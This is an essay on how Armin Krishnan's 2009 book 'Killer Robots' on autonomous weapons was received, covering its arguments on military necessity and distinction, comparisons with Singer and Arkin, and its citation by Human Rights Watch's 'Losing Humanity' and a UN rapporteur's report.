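# The reception and influence of Armin Krishnan's "Killer Robots"

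## The book's argument and its place beside Singer and Arkin in 2009

*Killer Robots: Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons* is an academic study of weapons that could choose and attack their own targets, and of the legal and ethical problems they raise. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar, published it with Ashgate in July 2009. Earlier that year, P. W. Singer, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, had published *Wired for War*, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, both also about military robots.

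Krishnan published the 216-page *Killer Robots* in 2009, while he was at the University of Texas at El Paso. According to his E-International Relations author profile, he later became an assistant professor of security studies at East Carolina University and wrote a German-language book on targeted killing.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Writers on the subject classify weapons by the role left to a person. A human in the loop must order each attack, a human on the loop can only supervise and override, and a human out of the loop plays no part once the weapon is active. AI-enabled targeting is a looser term for any use of AI to find, rank or track targets, whether or not a human approves the attack.

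The legal terms come from international humanitarian law, the laws of war, which limit whom armed forces may attack and how. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids targeting civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Military necessity allows only the force needed to defeat the enemy, within the other rules of war.

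### The six chapters

Krishnan opens the first chapter, on the rise of military robots, with a strike in Yemen in November 2002, when CIA operators fired a missile from a Predator drone at a moving car and killed the four men inside. The drone was not an autonomous weapon, because people flew it and fired the missile, and Krishnan treats the strike only as a glimpse of what might follow. He defines a robot as a programmed machine that can sense its surroundings and act on them. This definition excludes simple remote-controlled devices but includes cruise missiles, which he calls robot planes that are not expected to return. The chapter traces military robots from the First World War to the time of writing. By then, the Pentagon's fleet of unmanned aircraft had grown from 50 in 2000 to over 5,000, it had more than 6,000 ground robots, and more than 40 countries were reportedly developing robotic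 weapons. Krishnan cautions that existing robots can do little beyond the narrow job they were built for.

Krishnan discusses autonomy in the second chapter but gives a basic definition earlier. On page 4 he defines it as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, and on page 5 he describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that would identify targets and "trigger itself". These page references come from the notes to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an advocacy report that quotes the book at length. On pages 43 and 44 Krishnan describes a lower grade, "pre-programmed autonomy", in which a machine follows instructions from its designer or user and can hardly depart from them. His example is the Phalanx, a US Navy gun, first deployed at sea in 1980, that searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them by itself. It already counts as an autonomous weapon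 under the broad definition, at least when its crew leaves it to run alone. Krishnan's grading distinguishes it from a machine that could handle an unfamiliar situation on its own.

Strong AI is at the far end of the scale. In the early debate, the term meant machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general. Krishnan calls it "the Holy Grail in AI research" (p. 48) and reports that experts disagree about whether and when it will arrive. His argument depends little on the answer, because a machine with narrow AI, a gun and a list of target types is enough to raise the legal problem.

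In the third chapter, on the robotics revolution in warfare, Krishnan discusses what happens as human command declines. He argues that militaries want robots partly because rich societies have grown less willing to lose soldiers, and because machines draw no salary and feel no fear. He describes a US Army split between traditionalists, who do not want machines making decisions, and revolutionaries, who do, and he expects public pressure to defeat the traditionalists.

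The book's most original argument, in the fourth chapter, on legality, is about military necessity. Lawyers usually treat necessity as a limit, since force beyond what victory requires is unlawful. Krishnan points out on page 91 that technology changes what victory requires. If autonomous weapons prove far better than anything else, an army that declines to use them fights at a disadvantage, so its commanders can plead necessity for using them, and its enemies can do the same. Necessity then drives the use of these weapons instead of limiting it, and the process ends in what Krishnan calls "the complete automation of war". The argument is much harder to dismiss as a forecast of how governments would argue than as legal doctrine. It goes too far as doctrine because necessity cannot excuse a breach of the other rules, and a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants stays unlawful however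 useful it is.

Krishnan also doubts that the machines could meet the rule of distinction. He writes on page 99 that telling a civilian from an armed insurgent "could be beyond anything machine perception could possibly do". He adds the "frame problem", in which a robot can misjudge a situation because its software holds only an incomplete picture of the world around it.

The main claim of the ethics chapter, on page 130, is that most people have a strong natural inhibition against killing, and that this has been one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war. Robots have no such inhibition. The chapter also covers wider worries, such as robots displacing human workers and whether robots should have rights. The last chapter, on dangerous futures and arms control, contains the most speculative material, including wars fought with swarms of tiny robots and machines that turn on their makers.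 Krishnan also makes a plainer political point there, suggesting on page 150 that states with robotic forces "might behave more aggressively" because leaders who risk no soldiers have less to lose by going to war. His remedy is regulation through international law.

### Limits or a ban

Krishnan's strongest wording on regulation is on page 92, where he follows the necessity argument to its conclusion and suggests that governments might have to "restrict, or maybe even prohibit" such weapons early, before the race to automate gets going. He hedges the suggestion twice and treats prohibition as the furthest option. The same year, he published an article titled "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*.

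Krishnan returned to the question in May 2013 in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, published on the world politics website E-International Relations. By then Human Rights Watch had demanded a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but Krishnan did not join the demand. He separated defensive systems, such as missile defences and border guns, from offensive ones that would search for targets where civilians live. Defensive systems had existed since the early 1980s, and he noted that few people thought them less moral than other weapons used for the same purpose. He also distinguished machines sent against one target that a person has already chosen, machines that attack according to fixed rules, and machines that learn for themselves. He wrote that machines with fixed rules could obey the laws of war given the right safeguards, though an enemy who worked out the rules could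 beat them, but he expected self-learning machines to be very hard to control.

Krishnan's reason for limiting autonomous weapons had also changed. In the book, the danger comes from competition between armies. In the article, it comes from a government that removes the safeguards when it faces defeat, or that uses the machines against its own people, since robots, unlike most soldiers, would not hesitate to carry out a massacre. He therefore favoured international limits on the uses and capabilities of autonomous weapons, "especially uses outside of war zones" (by which he meant domestic counterterrorism and policing) and offensive roles. Judging by page 92 and the 2013 article, he considered a full ban but never supported one.

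### Singer's survey and Arkin's design

Singer asked a broader question than Krishnan did, about how robots will affect war and the people who fight it and vote for it. *Wired for War* is about 500 pages long and written for the general public. Its first half describes the machines and the people who build them, and its second half describes the consequences. In a June 2009 review on the technology site Slashdot, JR Peck described the book as full of popular culture and science fiction, with much about what the machines could do and very little about how they did it. According to Major Franklin Rosenblatt's review, Singer's gravest concern was that robots would make going to war easier than ever. Krishnan makes the same point on page 150 of *Killer Robots*.

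Singer's proposed legal limits were in one respect stricter than Krishnan's. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, an essay that Mind Hacks' *A war of algorithms* (2009) traced to *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) wrote that governments must either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start working out legal answers. If they went ahead with such robots, he wanted the machines to use only non-lethal weapons on their own authority, with a person authorising any lethal shot. Read literally, this rule would forbid a defensive gun that kills unaided, which Krishnan's 2013 limits would leave room for. Singer also wanted tight limits on a robot's right to defend itself, and criminal liability for programmers and commanders whose machines broke the law.

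Arkin approached the subject as an engineer, asking whether a robot could obey the laws of war, and perhaps obey them better than soldiers do. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* draws on research for the US Army and other defence sponsors, and presents a software design for such a robot, with formal notation and a prototype, to roboticists and military policymakers. Jiou Park's synopsis of the book, on the law site Just Security, lists four parts of the design. The best known is the ethical governor, a software check that blocks a robot from firing when an attack would break the laws of war or the robot's orders. The other three build the rules into the robot's choice of action, adjust its constraints after a mistake, and tell human operators what they are responsible for.

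The governor works on a proposed attack after the rest of the robot has suggested it. The robot's sensors first have to label the target, say as a combatant, and attach a certainty score λ to the label. If the score falls below a threshold τ that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look. The governor then runs through a list of yes-or-no constraints. Some are prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Others are obligations from the robot's orders, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. An attack passes this stage only if

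$$\lambda \ge \tau,\quad \text{no prohibition applies},\quad \text{and at least one obligation applies.}$$

So a lawful target is not enough. Unless its orders also require the attack, the robot holds fire.

The governor checks proportionality second. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers each position from which a shot would work. It rejects any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage from each of the others, and keeps the least harmful. It then compares that harm with a ceiling based on the target's importance, scored from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a score of 1 justified no collateral damage and a score of 5 justified a high level of it. If the harm exceeds the ceiling, the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

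Arkin's group ran this in a simulator with an unmanned aircraft. In one test the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. Every weapon radius and damage ceiling in these tests was hypothetical. The tests show that the logic runs, but they cannot show that the ceilings are right. A person set those ceilings beforehand, and in doing so made the hardest part of the legal judgement, which is how much civilian harm a given target is worth.

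### A civilian or an insurgent

The disagreement is clear in the case of a robot guarding a checkpoint. A man in ordinary clothes walks toward it carrying a long object, wrapped in a blanket, that could be a farm tool or a rifle.

Under Singer's sample checklist, an autonomous robot checks whether the target is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, whether it is inside a free-fire zone, and whether friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. The list works for a tank because a tank can be recognised by its appearance. It doesn't help with the man at the checkpoint, as Singer acknowledges, because deciding who counts as an enemy is a judgement call, and it gets harder when enemies hide among civilians. He sees one advantage in using a robot, which can wait until someone shoots at it because no soldier dies if it waits too long. Under his rules, this robot might warn the man or use a non-lethal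 weapon, and a person would make any further decisions.

Under Arkin's design, the outcome depends on the certainty score. While the object is still wrapped, the score should be low, so the robot holds fire and moves to see better. Like Singer, Arkin sees it as an advantage that the robot doesn't need to protect itself. If the man uncovers a rifle and the score passes the threshold, the governor then checks the prohibitions, the orders and the damage estimate.

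Krishnan doubts that the score could ever be trusted. Sensors may be unable to tell insurgents from civilians, and insurgents would learn to conceal their weapons and exploit the robot's limitations. Concealment is the weaker objection to Arkin's design. An insurgent who hides a rifle well lowers the score, so a robot built to Arkin's plan doesn't shoot, which is bad for the soldiers behind it but doesn't harm civilians. Civilians die when the sensors are confident and wrong, as when a farmer's tool looks like a rifle and the score comes out high. The governor can't prevent this, because it acts only after the labelling. Arkin's design assumes that accurate labelling will one day be possible, and he acknowledged that telling soldiers from civilians was a daunting problem. So on this point the two men differ mostly about how good machine perception will get. They differ more deeply about soldiers.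 Arkin treats human emotion as a cause of atrocities and the reluctance to shoot as a weakness in battle, while Krishnan sees that reluctance as one of the best protections civilians have.

### Attention in 2009

Singer had by far the widest audience of the three. The *Financial Times* reviewed *Wired for War* alongside two other books on robots on 7 March 2009, according to Opinio Juris' *FT Review Essay on Battlefield Robots Books*. Krishnan's and Arkin's books were not yet out, so their absence from that review does not show a lack of interest in them. Peck gave *Wired for War* ten out of ten, and Rosenblatt called it a masterpiece.

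Arkin's ideas were circulating well before his book appeared in May 2009. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted about the 117-page technical report behind the book in January 2008 (*Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier on Security), and *The New York Times* quoted Arkin that November. The book carried praise from people who disagreed with it, including Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics who rejected the idea of an artificial conscience but called the book a "must read". Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, later described it on Just Security as an "indispensable reference point" for both sides, while doubting that anyone could reduce the laws of war to formulae. Two academics in security and military studies endorsed Krishnan's book, and most of its reviews appeared in specialist journals.

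## How reviewers, ethicists and legal scholars judged the book

Most published reviews of *Killer Robots* recommended it as an introduction to its subject. The ethicists and lawyers who wrote about autonomous weapons over the next decade gave it much less attention. Some cited it in passing, few debated its arguments, and at least one well-known legal article answered a point Krishnan had made but did not mention him.

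### Reviews and endorsements

*Choice*, an American magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy, rated the book "Highly recommended" for academic and professional readers at all levels. Its reviewer praised the bibliography and thought the book would suit an undergraduate course in engineering ethics or accompany a graduate course on unmanned systems. The *Australian Defence Force Journal* recommended it to policymakers and military planners, and suggested that academics new to the field use it as a textbook and "a departure point for their own work".

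Both judgements come from excerpts on the publisher's page for Krishnan's book. Neither excerpt contains a criticism, but that is weak evidence that the reviewers had none, because publishers choose favourable passages. The *Choice* excerpt also has an ellipsis after its opening line, where a reviewer would normally summarise the book and raise any complaints.

The same page carries two endorsements, which deserve less weight than the reviews because publishers usually ask for them before a book comes out. Nikolas Gardner of the US Air War College called the book a "highly original survey", and Darryl Howlett of the University of Southampton called it "path-breaking". Another excerpt, which is unsigned, ends with the words "the author has made great effort in this", an opening quotation mark and the word "path". A bookseller's page for the book cuts the line off at the same point. The quotation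 mark suggests that this reviewer was quoting Howlett's "path-breaking", though perhaps not in agreement.

Two lawyers reviewed the book independently. *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (Zwanenburg, 2010) appeared in *Human Rights & Human Welfare*, a University of Denver journal. Zwanenburg specializes in the laws of war, and the review brought the book to human rights readers two years before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*.

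The other lawyer, Vik Kanwar of Jindal Global Law School in India, treated the book as part of a small new literature. *Post-Human Humanitarian Law* (Kanwar, 2011), a review essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, discussed it together with Singer's book, Arkin's book and William Boothby's legal treatise, *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Wallach and Allen had already posted the essay's abstract on their machine ethics blog, in *Autonomy and Accountability in Robot Wars* (2010). Kanwar argued that the arrival of robots is less of a problem for the laws of war than "the gradual removal of humans", which is also the subject of Krishnan's third chapter, on the decline of human command. He credited the argument to the four books together, which put Krishnan in good company but didn't single out his contribution.

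### The author's uncertain attitude

A reviewer who went through *Killer Robots* chapter by chapter in a Central European journal of security studies praised its range of sources, from academic studies to military reports, and the space it gives to the history of the weapons. Less flatteringly, the reviewer located the core of the book in "the uncertain attitude of the author himself".

According to the reviewer, Krishnan expects robots to fight more precisely than soldiers, cut defence budgets and save lives. He thinks limited use of robots could make war less deadly, in contrast to nuclear weapons, and in some circumstances could even bring worldwide peace. But he also warns that robots could get out of control and possibly destroy life on Earth, and that political leaders may fail to grasp their power, as leaders did with nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

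These positions are compatible because the hopeful claims are about limited, supervised use and the frightening ones are about unsupervised use. A weapon can also make each war less deadly while making wars more common. If robots halved the deaths in an average war, but leaders who no longer risked their own soldiers fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. By 2009 no army had fought a war with the weapons Krishnan had in mind, so nobody could have measured either effect, and his uncertainty about them fairly reflected the evidence.

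It is a weakness elsewhere, because the dangers he lists are not equally plausible and he gives readers little help in deciding which to prepare for first. It is easy to imagine a government going to war more readily when it risks no soldiers, but machines that turn on their makers would have needed abilities that no robot had in 2009. The reviewer reports that Krishnan relayed a forecast of robots with human intelligence or better by 2030, which fits poorly with his statement that experts disagreed about whether strong AI would ever arrive.

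The Central European review mentions the legality chapter only briefly and leaves out the argument about military necessity. A reader of that review would expect the book to be mainly a technological forecast that also calls for regulation.

### Praise from an ethicist

Paul Robinson, a University of Ottawa professor who writes on military history and ethics, gave the clearest scholarly compliment. In *Jury Still Out on Killer Robots*, Robinson (2012) wrote that Krishnan and Arkin had studied the subject "in more depth" than Human Rights Watch had in its new report. He thought the report deserved credit for publicising what had been a rather esoteric subject.

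Robinson then assessed the three main arguments in *Losing Humanity* without drawing on either book. He thought the accountability argument was the strongest, since nobody can punish a machine. He was unsure about the claim that robots without emotions would make bad ethical decisions, because fear and anger make soldiers behave badly. He rejected the third argument, that autonomous robots would make leaders more willing to use force, because a drone flown from Las Vegas involves no more risk to its own side than a drone that flies itself.

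Robinson doesn't say so, but that objection also applies to Krishnan's suggestion that states with robotic forces might behave more aggressively. The objection doesn't refute this suggestion about robotic forces in general, but it does show that the suggestion is no reason to restrict autonomous weapons in particular, because remotely controlled weapons create the same temptation.

### Sparrow's two rounds

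The philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed the ethical debate in *Robots and Respect*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs* in spring 2016. Sparrow had been writing about the subject longer than Krishnan and had published his own article called "Killer Robots" in 2007. He presents most of the debate as two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics.

In the first round, Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers because they can accept more risk before firing, will have better sensors, and will not feel fear or anger. The critics reply that robots cannot reliably recognise a lawful target. Sparrow largely agrees with them. A robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even that would not be enough, because in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. It would also have to tell a badly wounded soldier, whom it may not lawfully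 attack, from one lying in ambush. To him, judging proportionality seems to require something close to strong AI.

Arkin's ethical governor doesn't help with recognising targets, and Sparrow objects that it also treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. Having the robot ask a person in difficult cases gives up much of the military benefit, which comes from speed and from working without a radio link. He adds that a machine unable to judge ethical questions cannot be trusted to notice when it faces one.

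Arkin's replies are stronger in the second exchange. He argues that some settings, such as submarine warfare and air combat, contain few civilians, and that tanks and warships are easier to recognise than insurgents. Sparrow accepts that robots might reliably distinguish military from civilian objects in such cases, though he still worries about enemies too badly damaged to fight. Arkin also argues that robots need only do better than human soldiers, who often behave badly. Sparrow answers that the proper standard is perfection, because soldiers could choose not to kill civilians unlawfully. On his view, a soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by saying that others kill three.

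Sparrow cites Krishnan once, in a note that also cites Human Rights Watch and the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. The note supports the idea that autonomy is a spectrum, with landmines at one end and human beings or strong AI at the other. Sparrow doesn't discuss Krishnan's version of this idea. His own definition reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. This excludes the Phalanx gun, which Krishnan had placed on the lower part of his scale.

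There were several other places where Sparrow could have used the book:

| Point in *Killer Robots* | Whom Sparrow cites on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Robots may be unable to tell civilians from insurgents (p. 99) | Human Rights Watch and the roboticist Noel Sharkey |
| Leaders who risk no soldiers may go to war more readily (p. 150) | Singer and his own earlier work |
| People's reluctance to kill restrains cruelty in war (p. 130) | Arkin, for the opposing view that emotions lead soldiers to act unethically |

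The last omission matters most, because Krishnan's claim about the reluctance to kill directly answers Arkin and would have fitted into the first round. Sparrow probably built the survey around Arkin because Arkin had claimed that robots could outperform soldiers and had a design to support the claim, which gave a philosopher something specific to attack. Krishnan's short book covered law, ethics, technology and arms control, and by 2016 other writers had made several of its points in articles devoted to them.

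Sparrow's conclusion also goes further than Krishnan's. He argues that sending a robot to kill people expresses disrespect for their humanity, and that this can justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He admits that the argument is weaker than critics might like, because it depends on widely shared attitudes about what counts as respect and would eventually stop holding if people got used to killer robots. Krishnan's case for limits is based on the dangers of an arms race and government abuse, so it doesn't depend on public revulsion.

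### A legal reply that left him out

In February 2013, Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a long attack on *Losing Humanity*. None of the 102 footnotes in Schmitt (2013) cites Krishnan. One note lists other writing on the legality of autonomous weapons, where Krishnan's book would be an obvious inclusion because it has "Legality" in its subtitle. The note names four other authors, all of whom had published articles in the previous two years. Of the four books in Kanwar's review essay, Schmitt cites only Boothby's treatise.

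Schmitt mainly argues that Human Rights Watch confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, he argues, a robot that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert where there are no civilians.

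If machines are as bad at distinction as Krishnan expects, the law would therefore forbid using them in a town, but not necessarily forbid the weapons themselves. His argument about military necessity also becomes harder to dismiss. A commander who wants robots for a desert or the open sea may not be breaking any other rule, so the usual reply, that necessity cannot excuse such a breach, may not apply.

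Schmitt also answers the objection that enemies could fool a robot by hiding their weapons or exploiting the limits of its sensors. Krishnan makes this objection in *Killer Robots*, which *Losing Humanity* cites, but Schmitt attributes it only to Human Rights Watch. He replies that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries to escape weapons operated by people, and that their success has never made those weapons unlawful in themselves. This is a convincing legal argument, but it doesn't show that a robot would cope with such deception as well as a soldier would.

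Schmitt is much more optimistic than Krishnan about machine perception. He lists sensors that can measure an object's shape and speed, identify what it is made of, intercept its communications and watch it for long periods. He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case shows that instruments can be more reliable than people under stress. But Krishnan doubted that machines could tell whether a man in ordinary clothes is an insurgent, which is much harder than measuring a climb.

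### Later bibliographies

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists both *Killer Robots* and Krishnan's 2013 article for E-International Relations in the bibliography of *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, which has entries up to late 2015. This is a modest distinction, because the bibliography also includes blog posts, a YouTube video and a *Daily Mail* story about killer drones.

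A more selective list from Geneva omits Krishnan. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), which researchers at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies prepared as an introduction for other researchers, has about 175 entries on law, responsibility, technology and ethics. It also omits *Wired for War* and Arkin's 2009 book, and the compilers say it is not exhaustive, so the omission is little evidence of what they thought of Krishnan's work. Most of the entries date from after 2012, when the subject had grown quickly and newer work was easy to find. Age alone didn't exclude a work, though, since the list includes Sparrow's 2007 article. It also includes a 2015 article by Michał Klincewicz on autonomous weapons and the frame problem, a difficulty that Krishnan had raised six years earlier.

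## How Human Rights Watch and a UN rapporteur used the book

Campaigners used *Killer Robots* far more than academics did. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, the first major report on autonomous weapons by a civil society group. The 50-page report called for a treaty to ban the weapons before any country built them. Its main author was Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both organisations.

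Docherty cited Krishnan's book in 19 of the report's 183 notes, compared with 13 for Arkin and 11 for Singer. Only the roboticist Noel Sharkey appears in more, with 20. Two of the 19 notes refer to Krishnan's book as a whole, and the other 17 cite only 13 of its 216 pages. About half of those 17 give a definition or some background on artificial intelligence, and the rest support the report's arguments.

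### Nineteen notes

Docherty took her definition of autonomy from page 4 of Krishnan's book and her description of a fully autonomous weapon from page 5. To decide which weapons the treaty would cover, she instead divided them into those with a human in, on or out of the loop, without citing Krishnan. She proposed to ban weapons with a human out of the loop, along with any weapon whose human supervisor has so little control that the supervision makes no real difference.

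Docherty drew on pages 43 and 44 of Krishnan's book for a harder case, the Phalanx gun. She wanted to treat such guns as forerunners of the weapons she opposed and keep them outside the ban. Her main authority was Sharkey, who separates automatic robots, such as an arm that paints cars, from autonomous ones, which can work in surroundings that nobody has arranged for them. In a note, she added that Krishnan, whose book she called "comprehensive", drew the lines differently but also placed the Phalanx short of full autonomy. She still had doubts about these guns. Singer had pointed out that the operator of a land-based version has half a second to overrule it.

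Docherty cited Krishnan for the view that experts disagreed about whether strong AI would ever arrive. The same note cites Sharkey, who had told her by email that it would remain science fiction for at least 100 years, and the legal scholar John McGinnis, who saw "a substantial possibility" of it. She thought that even a machine with human intelligence would lack compassion, so her conclusion didn't depend on who was right.

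Docherty made two objections about distinction. The lesser was that robots' sensors were poor, which engineers might fix, and here she quoted page 99 of Krishnan's book, on whether machine perception could tell a civilian from an armed insurgent. Her more serious objection was that a robot could not read people's intentions, and for this she drew on Sharkey, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. In an example she adapted from Guarini and Bello, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would understand the scene, but a robot might see one person charging and two people with weapons.

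Guarini and Bello were right that a machine without emotions could not use its own states to predict what people feel or do, but it might learn to recognise fear from a face or voice without feeling any. If it could, the case for a permanent ban would depend more on the arguments about compassion and responsibility.

Docherty relied on Krishnan most heavily in discussing military necessity. One note cites page 91 for the ordinary meaning of the rule. Three more cite pages 91 and 92 for his warning that once autonomous weapons proved superior, armies would invoke military necessity to justify using them. Those three notes cite no other writer, so the argument came from his book.

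Krishnan's warning that necessity would favour the use of robots fits awkwardly into the report. Docherty also argues that robots would break the rule of necessity. A robot sentry that had shot an intruder once might fail to detect whether he was badly wounded or faking, and might shoot him again needlessly. Both arguments can be true, since Docherty's concerns a single shot and Krishnan's concerns whether an army uses the weapon at all. But if autonomous weapons can never obey the laws of war, as Docherty concludes, a plea of necessity could not make them lawful. Krishnan's warning would have been stronger if the report had presented it explicitly as a fallback argument that even if some uses are lawful, they will create pressure for others.

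Docherty answered Arkin's case for soldiers without emotions with Krishnan's page 130, on people's reluctance to kill. Sparrow's survey of the debate four years later did not set Krishnan directly against Arkin on emotion. Docherty also cited the philosopher Jonathan Glover on military training, which tries to make soldiers kill coldly, almost as robots would. Glover's point supports Krishnan, since nobody would need such training if killing came easily. But it also makes this reluctance look like a weaker safeguard, because an army that has already trained it out of its soldiers loses less of it by replacing them with machines.

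Docherty relied less on Krishnan for the other two arguments. On whether robots would make war easier to start, she cited Singer six times and Krishnan once (p. 150). Singer had already observed that people with very different worldviews agreed that robots would do so. On responsibility, her main source was Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots", which she cited in eight notes.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it. With an autonomous weapon, he wrote, the programmer cannot predict its choices, the commander does not control them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Docherty followed the same reasoning and also considered whether the manufacturer could be responsible. She cited pages 43 and 105 of Krishnan's book only when considering whether the robot itself could be responsible.

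### A fair reading, but a selective one

Docherty quoted Krishnan accurately. She kept both hedges in his suggestion on page 92 about restricting or prohibiting autonomous weapons, and she did not claim that he supported a ban. Her conclusions are firmer than his. Krishnan wrote that telling a civilian from an insurgent *could* be beyond machine perception, while Human Rights Watch concluded that autonomous weapons *would* be incapable of meeting the legal standard. Docherty had other sources for this stronger claim.

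The selection of citations is less fair to Krishnan. He also wrote that robots might fight more precisely than soldiers and that limited use of them could make war less deadly, but none of the 19 notes cites him for either view. *Losing Humanity* presents the case for the weapons through Arkin and cites Krishnan almost entirely for objections. Someone who knew his book only through the report would think he firmly opposed the weapons.

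In an article for E-International Relations in May 2013, a month after the campaign for a ban began, Krishnan argued that greater autonomy, in the sense of a better ability to pick out targets, could lead to "much better humanitarian outcomes". He was referring to defensive systems, and Docherty's proposed ban would also have exempted the existing ones. They disagreed about offensive machines, which he wanted to limit and she wanted nobody to build.

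### Four citations at the United Nations

A few months later, Christof Heyns (2013) used the book in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which examined autonomous weapons for the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns, a South African law professor, was the special rapporteur, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings. He used Krishnan much less than Docherty had, and he used Singer more than any other source.

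| Writer | Notes in *Losing Humanity* (of 183) | Notes in Heyns's report (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | 20 | 3 |
| Krishnan | 19 | 4 |
| Arkin | 13 | 6 |
| Singer | 11 | 10 |
| Sparrow | 8 | 2 |
| Peter Asaro, philosopher | 4 | 7 |

Heyns first cited Krishnan, at page 150, when he argued that if the side with robots lost few lives in war, the public might lose interest and let the decision to fight become a financial or diplomatic matter, until armed conflict became normal. His second citation, to pages 98 and 99, supports his point that a robot might attack because it had misunderstood its surroundings, though he added that people make this mistake too. The third, to page 105, concerns a possible system for dividing legal responsibility among the people involved, such as programmers, manufacturers and commanders. The fourth, to page 113, is about governments using robots against their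 own people, since robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

Docherty had cited the first three of these passages, and Heyns cited her report several times, so he or his assistants may have found the book through it. They probably also consulted the book itself, because Heyns cited two of the pages for different points. He cited page 150 on the indifference of the public, where Docherty had cited it on the aggression of states, and page 105 on the division of blame among people, where she had cited it on the responsibility of the robot. He also cited page 113, which she never did, although she too warned that dictators could use robots without fearing a mutiny. Jiou Park, one of the four assistants Heyns thanked, also wrote the Just Security synopsis of Arkin's book.

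Heyns addressed an objection to the claim about easier wars. The objection was that if a weapon is bad because it spares its users' lives, then drones and high-altitude bombing are bad for the same reason. He replied that reducing a soldier's risk differs from removing it, because a conflict in which one side risks nobody is closer to one-sided killing than to war. This is a serious argument about riskless fighting, but it doesn't answer Robinson's point about remotely controlled drones. Heyns partly conceded that point by describing autonomous weapons as the extreme form of a problem that drones already posed.

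Heyns's report does not cite pages 91 and 92, the most original part of Krishnan's book, though Heyns had a similar worry. He recalled that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that states often drop such restraint once a technology promises an advantage. On the difficulty of acting in time, he cited David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it early, and that later it is too widespread, and too many interests depend on it, for regulation to be easy. Heyns could argue for early action without any claim about military necessity, so he avoided the legal difficulty in Krishnan's version.

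Heyns's recommendations were nevertheless closer to Krishnan's position than Docherty's were. Heyns thought that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war in some cases, such as when a system only returns fire on a traditional battlefield, but not in others, such as when a civilian is carrying a large piece of metal. He asked states to suspend testing, production and use of the weapons until they had agreed on international rules, which could be either limits or a ban, and he asked for a panel of experts to report within a year. But Heyns, drawing on Asaro, also asked whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide to kill anyone, even an enemy soldier, and said that if it is, no technical improvement could justify the weapons.

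### The name of the campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. There is little evidence that it took its name from Krishnan's book. Sparrow had used "Killer Robots" as a title two years before Krishnan did, and the phrase was familiar from science fiction long before that.

The best evidence of how Human Rights Watch used Krishnan's book is a note in *Losing Humanity* about the names for these weapons. For the term "killer robots", the organisation cited a telephone interview with Sharkey on 6 September 2012, then referred readers to Krishnan's book with the words "see also generally". Docherty did not thank Krishnan in the report, but she thanked Sharkey for checking its technical content and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, for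 encouraging the organisations to take up the subject.

The campaign's name most likely came from the report's subtitle, *The Case against Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch had chosen five months earlier. Its staff had seen the phrase in several places, including Krishnan's book, and could have chosen it without him. The campaign soon became the phrase's best-known user. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a policy paper against a ban, the philosopher Vincent Müller listed the various names for the weapons and cited the campaign's website for "killer robots".

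Diplomats preferred drier terms than "killer robots". Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics" and accepted that people might criticise the more popular phrase as emotive, though he thought the strong reactions behind it deserved attention. The United Nations settled on "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

### What the campaign remembered

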